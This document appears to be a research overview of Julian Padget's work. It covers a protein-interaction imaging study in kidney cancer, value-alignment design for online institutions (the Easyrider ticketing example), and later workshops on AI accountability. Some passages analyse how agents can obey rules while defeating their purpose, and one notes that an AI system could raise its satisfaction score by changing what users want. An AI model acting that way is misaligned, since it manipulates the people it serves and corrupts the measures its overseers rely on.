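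Safrygina, Applebee and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial functional mapping of hypoxia inducible factor heterodimerisation and immune checkpoint regulators*, used fluorescent dyes to measure the pairing. When the proteins are within about 10 nanometres of each other, energy passes from one dye (the donor) to the other (the acceptor), and the donor's glow fades sooner. The measure is

`Ef = (1 − τ_DA / τ_D) × 100`

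where `τ_D` is how long the donor glows on its own and `τ_DA` is how long it glows with the acceptor present. A higher figure means that the proteins are closer together, and the team treated anything below 4% as no interaction.

Padget co-authored the paper, which introduces a program called FuncOmap. Under the previous method, researchers marked regions of an image by hand and plotted the averages, which hid where in the tissue the pairing occurred. FuncOmap finds the regions automatically and colours them on the image, and a clinician can point to a region to see its figures. ART-AI's *Elena Safrygina* describes a plan to use machine learning, but the published program uses a standard method to separate signal from background, then simple arithmetic. This makes it easier to check, because a user can trace each colour back to two measured times.

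The median figure was 6.70% in normal kidney tissue, compared with 13.6% and 9.30% in tumours from two patients. Two of the five tumours in the study had less pairing than the normal tissue, which was surprising because many researchers see HIF2α as the main driver of this cancer. The team called for a larger study because this one had only five patients. The study also didn't test whether the measurement predicts who will respond to belzutifan. Safrygina's thesis, *Spatiotemporal mapping and analysis of protein functional states* (2026), also covers melanoma, including interactions between proteins before and after immunotherapy.

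## Padget's work on value alignment, policy and accountability since 2022

The agents in Morris Martin's work could report a problem with a rule but had no way to query its purpose. Padget has studied the purpose of rules in a series of papers on value alignment, which means making an AI system act in keeping with human values. He wrote them with Pablo Noriega of IIIA-CSIC in Spain, Harko Verhagen of Stockholm University and Mark d'Inverno of Goldsmiths, University of London. In *Ethical Online AI Systems through Conscientious Design* (2021), Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues argued that online communities of people and AI systems were starting to behave like human societies and needed equally reliable governance.

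*Policy Modeling and Reasoning in Sociotechnical Systems*, by De Vos, Fornara and colleagues, summarises a 2025 talk in which Padget and Verhagen explained why they had turned to values. For many years the two had believed norms were the right technology for building human requirements into a system. They came to think norms are precise but "brittle", hard to write and harder to maintain. They said values don't solve this but give people a context for writing and revising norms. For example, if the designer of Morris Martin's building had recorded that the capacity limit was for fire safety, whoever reviewed a complaint would have had a reason to keep the limit.

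### A narrower alignment problem

The main paper from this period is *Addressing the Value Alignment Problem through Online Institutions* (2023), by Noriega, Verhagen, Padget and d'Inverno. It starts from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's challenge to build systems that are "provably aligned with human values". It divides this into the tasks of putting values into a system and assessing whether the system then serves them. "Provably" here means that people can check the alignment by some objective method, which need not be a mathematical proof.

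They take on these tasks only for online institutions, which are systems where people and programs deal with one another under rules that the system enforces. Uber and Amazon are two of their examples. They offer a method for designing particular systems and say it isn't a general solution. They claim that aligning an online institution involves the same requirements as aligning any other AI system, but they hadn't yet tried the method on other kinds of AI system.

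With this restriction, Noriega and colleagues mostly leave the participants as they are and put the values into the rules and facilities around them, whereas much alignment research tries to give an AI system good values of its own. Their method continues Padget's earlier approach of governing agents from outside. The exception is software that acts for the institution, such as a program that enforces its norms, because the designer can build values into it directly.

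### What counts as an online institution

Participants can enter and leave an online institution, and nobody knows in advance who they will be. They interact only through its interface. At any moment the institution has a single shared state, made up of a finite set of observable facts. Only actions and events that the institution recognises can change this state, much as in InstAL.

The design has three connected parts. In a train-ticket service, they would be:

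- **World:** the passengers, trains, payments and tickets that matter to the service.
- **Institution:** a model of that part of the world, with the rules for buying and returning tickets.
- **Technology:** the software and data that run the service.

When a passenger buys a ticket, all three must change together. If the passenger has paid but the database shows no sale, the parts no longer match. The institution must also resist tampering and fit the law, technical standards and business practices around it.

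*Design heuristics for ethical online institutions* (2022), by Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues, describes institutions in which an action has an effect only if it complies with the rules. This is stricter than a norm that an agent can break and answer for later. Sanctions still have a place. In the paper's ticket service, travel agencies post a bond to cover any harm they cause and pay a fine when something goes wrong.

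### From a value to a number

The whole method depends on the "Objective Stance", the assumption that how well an institution serves a value can be measured from the state of the world.

1. The institution's state is a finite set of observable facts.
2. A value makes some states preferable to others.
3. The designers can therefore choose preferable states as goals.
4. For each goal, they can define a function that scores every state, and an "aspiration level" that a satisfactory state must reach.
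5. They can combine the scores for a value's goals into a score for the value, and then combine the scores for several values.

The paper describes these functions in words. In symbols, let `f_g(s)` be the degree to which state `s` satisfies goal `g`, and let `t_g` be the aspiration level. The state is good enough for that goal if `f_g(s) ≥ t_g`. If action `a` turns state `s` into state `a(s)`, its effect on the goal is

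`f_g(a(s)) − f_g(s)`

A positive result means the action helps. The same action may help one goal and harm another, so the designers calculate its effect on each.

They can then make an action possible or remove it, write norms that encourage or restrict it, or give participants information that may affect their decisions. Doing this for every action would produce far too many rules, so the authors recommend starting with the actions that most affect the most important goals.

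The 2022 paper applies this process to several values in Easyrider, a fictional service through which a railway company sells tickets to passengers and travel agencies. One of these values is flexibility, which passengers want as part of convenience.

| Step | Result for flexibility |
|---|---|
| Desired outcome | Passengers can buy tickets at the last minute |
| Means | Later purchasing deadlines; ticket machines at stations |
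| Norm | Passengers may buy or return a ticket until five minutes before departure |
| Observable facts | Tickets sold close to departure; tickets issued by machines |
| Threshold | Late purchases make up more than 10% of total sales |

Suppose Easyrider sells 20,000 tickets in a week. If passengers buy 2,400 of them late, the figure is 12% and the service passes. If they buy 1,600 late, the figure is 8% and the service fails. The designers would then work back through the steps, perhaps adding machines or asking passengers again what they meant by flexibility.

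The rule also affects the company's values. To earn an adequate return on its investment, the company wants 60% to 80% of the seats in a carriage occupied. Late sales might fill empty seats, but passengers could also return tickets too late for the company to resell them.

### What the number misses

Easyrider could pass the flexibility test without being flexible. The norm covers both purchases and returns, but the measure counts only sales. Passengers who book early because they know they can return the ticket benefit from flexibility but lower the percentage. The company could also raise the percentage by making early booking harder.

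Noriega and colleagues have a reasonable answer to this kind of failure, since they expect the first measures to be imperfect and want designers to revise them throughout the system's life. A dissatisfied stakeholder can ask designers to add another observable fact, such as the number of returns. In the 2023 paper, they also say that a goal stands for a value only within one institution, and only because the people involved in its design have agreed that it does.

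This works when somebody notices the fault and the institution can observe the missing fact. Privacy is harder because an employee could secretly copy passengers' travel records without changing the institution's state, and no function of that state could then detect the copying. The design requires the institution to keep its information secure, but a privacy score would only be as reliable as that security.

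The treatment of accountability, one of the values in ART-AI's name, has a different weakness. Easyrider treats accountability and transparency as satisfied if the service can produce at least all the reports the law requires. Those reports could be useful evidence in a dispute, but a company could produce them all and still have nobody who accepts responsibility for a failure.

Combining the scores also poses a mathematical problem, because an order of preference shows which of two states is better for a goal but not how much better. Adding a flexibility score to a profit score may therefore be meaningless. Thresholds partly avoid this problem, because the designers can require each goal to reach its own aspiration level without putting all the goals on a common scale.

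Sometimes, though, no possible state will satisfy every threshold. The 2022 paper suggests that stakeholders can then usually compromise by changing how they combine the scores, simplifying the measures or relaxing the thresholds. Any real negotiation needs some flexibility of this kind, but it also means that a system can become "aligned" because people expect less of it. Anyone checking the result therefore needs to see how the thresholds have changed as well as the latest score.

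### Who chooses the values

The design of every online institution involves at least three kinds of people: an owner, the engineers who build it, and its users. "Conscientious design" is an approach in which all three take part from the first plans until the system closes. It uses three broad categories of value to check for omissions. Thoroughness covers technical quality, mindfulness covers people's needs and the effects on them, and responsibility covers the relation between the system and its wider setting.

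In the 2022 paper, the owner starts the process by giving the engineer goals and values. The engineer also finds out what the users value. The owner's values take priority in the decision to deploy the system, and the users' values take priority when the participants evaluate it. The owner then decides whether to release a new version.

The 2023 paper assumes that the participants can agree on values, goals and measures. To check the result, they assess three things:

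- **Effectiveness:** whether the rules achieve the agreed goals.
- **Adequacy:** whether they do so at a reasonable cost and without bad side effects.
- **Acceptability:** whether each participant finds the rules satisfactory by their own values and measures.

The last test keeps disagreement visible, whereas an overall score based only on the agreed goals would hide it. For example, Easyrider's late-ticket rule might reach its 10% target at little cost, and travel agencies might still object that returns were reducing their profits.

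But the method gives the agencies no way to overrule the owner. According to the 2022 paper, the owner makes the final decision, and the system's success depends on its users. Users who can leave have some power over an owner, but those without an alternative, such as passengers on a line with only one train operator, have much less.

People who neither run nor use the system have even less say. The authors call them indirect stakeholders, and in Easyrider they include people living in the cities the trains serve. Mindfulness and responsibility both require the designers to consider these people, but they take no part in the decisions. Morris Martin's voting system also left them out.

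*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats the question of whose interests count as a source of misalignment separate from a system's goals and from who knows what about it. On this view, perfect alignment is impossible, and institutions have to keep negotiating, auditing and correcting. Conscientious design provides much of what they need to do this, but it lacks a way for outsiders to challenge the owner's choice of whom to consult.

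### Agents that get round the rules

Noriega and colleagues don't assume that participants are honest or competent. They treat each participant's reasoning as "opaque" to the institution and say that participants may be malevolent or work for different people. The interface protects the institution. The institution decides whom to admit, and an action it doesn't recognise can't change its state. A program trying to issue itself a free ticket would have to get past these controls.

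This is a strong defence for actions inside the institution, provided the software works. The paper requires a sound design to resist tampering, but doesn't test an implementation against attackers. The defence also doesn't cover actions outside the institution. Two travel agencies could fix prices by telephone, then enter valid transactions. Easyrider might record a suspicious pattern of prices, but it couldn't record the agreement behind it.

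An agent can also defeat the purpose of a rule while obeying it. For example, a program could buy the last seats on a busy train ten minutes before departure and resell them elsewhere at a higher price. Each purchase would be valid, and would even raise Easyrider's flexibility score. The authors' best answer is again continued revision, since the designers could limit bulk purchases, but they would first have to learn about the resales, probably from passengers' complaints.

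The method has not had a trial that would show how often such problems arise. The authors call Easyrider a "toy example", and the 2023 paper reports no experiment. Together, the papers describe in detail the decisions that designers need to make, but they give no evidence that following this account leads to better-aligned systems.

### Alignment as a continuing process

Jack McKinlay, an ART-AI student, reviewed the wider field with De Vos, Janina Hoffmann and Andreas Theodorou, but without Padget, in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2026). They found that researchers often define value alignment vaguely, in conflicting ways or not at all. They analysed the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of 172 papers, then 85 of the papers in full, and grouped their findings into six themes.

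They define value alignment as "an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents". The process is meant to express abstract values and put them into practice in different settings. It has to allow for the limited reasoning of people and machines, and for conflicts between different groups' values.

Conscientious design is also a continuing process, so the two approaches differ less than their definitions suggest. The 2025 version of *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* cites both the 2022 and 2023 papers on online institutions. The approaches differ more in how they treat agents. Noriega and colleagues don't need to know how an agent reasons, because the institution governs what it does. McKinlay and colleagues include how agents learn values, reason with them, and communicate with people. They also point out that AI systems may change the values people hold. This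 is a problem for any method that measures success by users' satisfaction, because a system could score well by changing what its users want.

The review is limited because one person coded all the papers and the literature search ended in November 2023, before most of the research on agents built from language models. The team also favoured papers about building aligned systems over papers about governing AI for the full analysis, so the review is a weaker guide to governance.

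### Projects, workshops and evidence

Padget also took part in a series of projects and public activities, several of which have very little documentation. From July 2022 to December 2023 Padget led a project called "Innovate UK with BBFC", according to the University of Bath. The BBFC is the British Board of Film Classification, which gives films their age ratings, and Innovate UK is a public funding agency. A. Kyprianou and V. Namboodiri were co-investigators. The University's entry doesn't describe the work or its results.

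The University of Bath's *Policy Modelling and Reasoning* lists Padget as an organiser of a workshop on policy modelling held at Shonan, Japan, from 27 February to 2 March 2023. The other organisers were De Vos, Ken Satoh of Japan's National Institute of Informatics and Sabrina Kirrane of the Vienna University of Economics and Business. In ART-AI's *Deborah Morgan's visit to Japan* (2023), Morgan describes legal scholars, logicians and specialists in machine-readable web data working together on real examples. Morgan presented the research on regulatory sandboxes at the workshop and joined a project that grew out of it.

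De Vos and three colleagues organised a follow-up in summer 2025 at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars (ART-AI, *Marina De Vos at Dagstuhl*, 2025). Padget attended, though not as an organiser, and gave the talk on values with Verhagen. De Vos and colleagues use "policy" to mean an explicit representation that a machine can process and that guides the decisions of a person, organisation or agent. A policy comes between a general norm and the software that carries it out.

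The seminar's organisers separate three questions about a policy that are easy to confuse. In Easyrider, these would be whether the five-minute rule reflects what passengers need, whether the ticketing process as designed follows the rule, and whether actual sales follow it. Software can do much of the checking for the second and third, but the first requires people to return to the argument about values.

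De Vos and Padget jointly led the project "A model and architecture for multi-context, value-aware agents" from June 2023 to March 2024. The title suggests a subject close to that of the 2023 paper, but the University of Bath publishes only the title, the dates and the two names, which don't show what they built or found.

The University also records that Padget gave "Evidence to Parliamentary Committee" on 26 March 2025. The entry doesn't name the committee or the inquiry, include the text, or show whether the evidence was written or spoken. It also doesn't show what Padget recommended or whether Parliament took it up.

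That May, Padget ran a one-hour session in Bath for people who approve, develop or maintain systems that contain AI, focusing on systems that use data to support decisions. The Bath Institute for Digital Security & Behaviour's *Bias and the art of AI systems development* advertised it as a practical workshop. Padget also led a small funded project for the CEN standards meeting held in Vienna that August. The University of Bath doesn't give the working group's subject or Padget's contribution to it.

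Padget's most direct public work on accountability was a workshop at Bath on 12 and 13 January 2026, organised with Andrew Peck of Loughborough University. Nineteen people from universities and industry attended, according to *Researchers explore accountability in safety-critical AI* (2026), published by the Bath institute IDSB. They discussed risk and who should answer for harm when AI operates in settings where a failure could injure or kill people.

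ART-AI's *Responsibility and Accountability in Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives self-driving vehicles, decision support for national defence and healthcare robots as examples. The organisers were particularly interested in adaptive AI, meaning systems that change as they operate. The version of such a system that causes an accident may differ from the one somebody approved, which makes it harder to divide responsibility between the developer and the operator. An insurer needs some idea of how that responsibility would be divided before it can price the risk.

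The workshop was part of a wider project to inform government policy and the insurance industry, and the organisers planned to use it for a white paper on both safety-critical uses and insurance. The IDSB and ART-AI pages about the event give its aims and programme but no findings.
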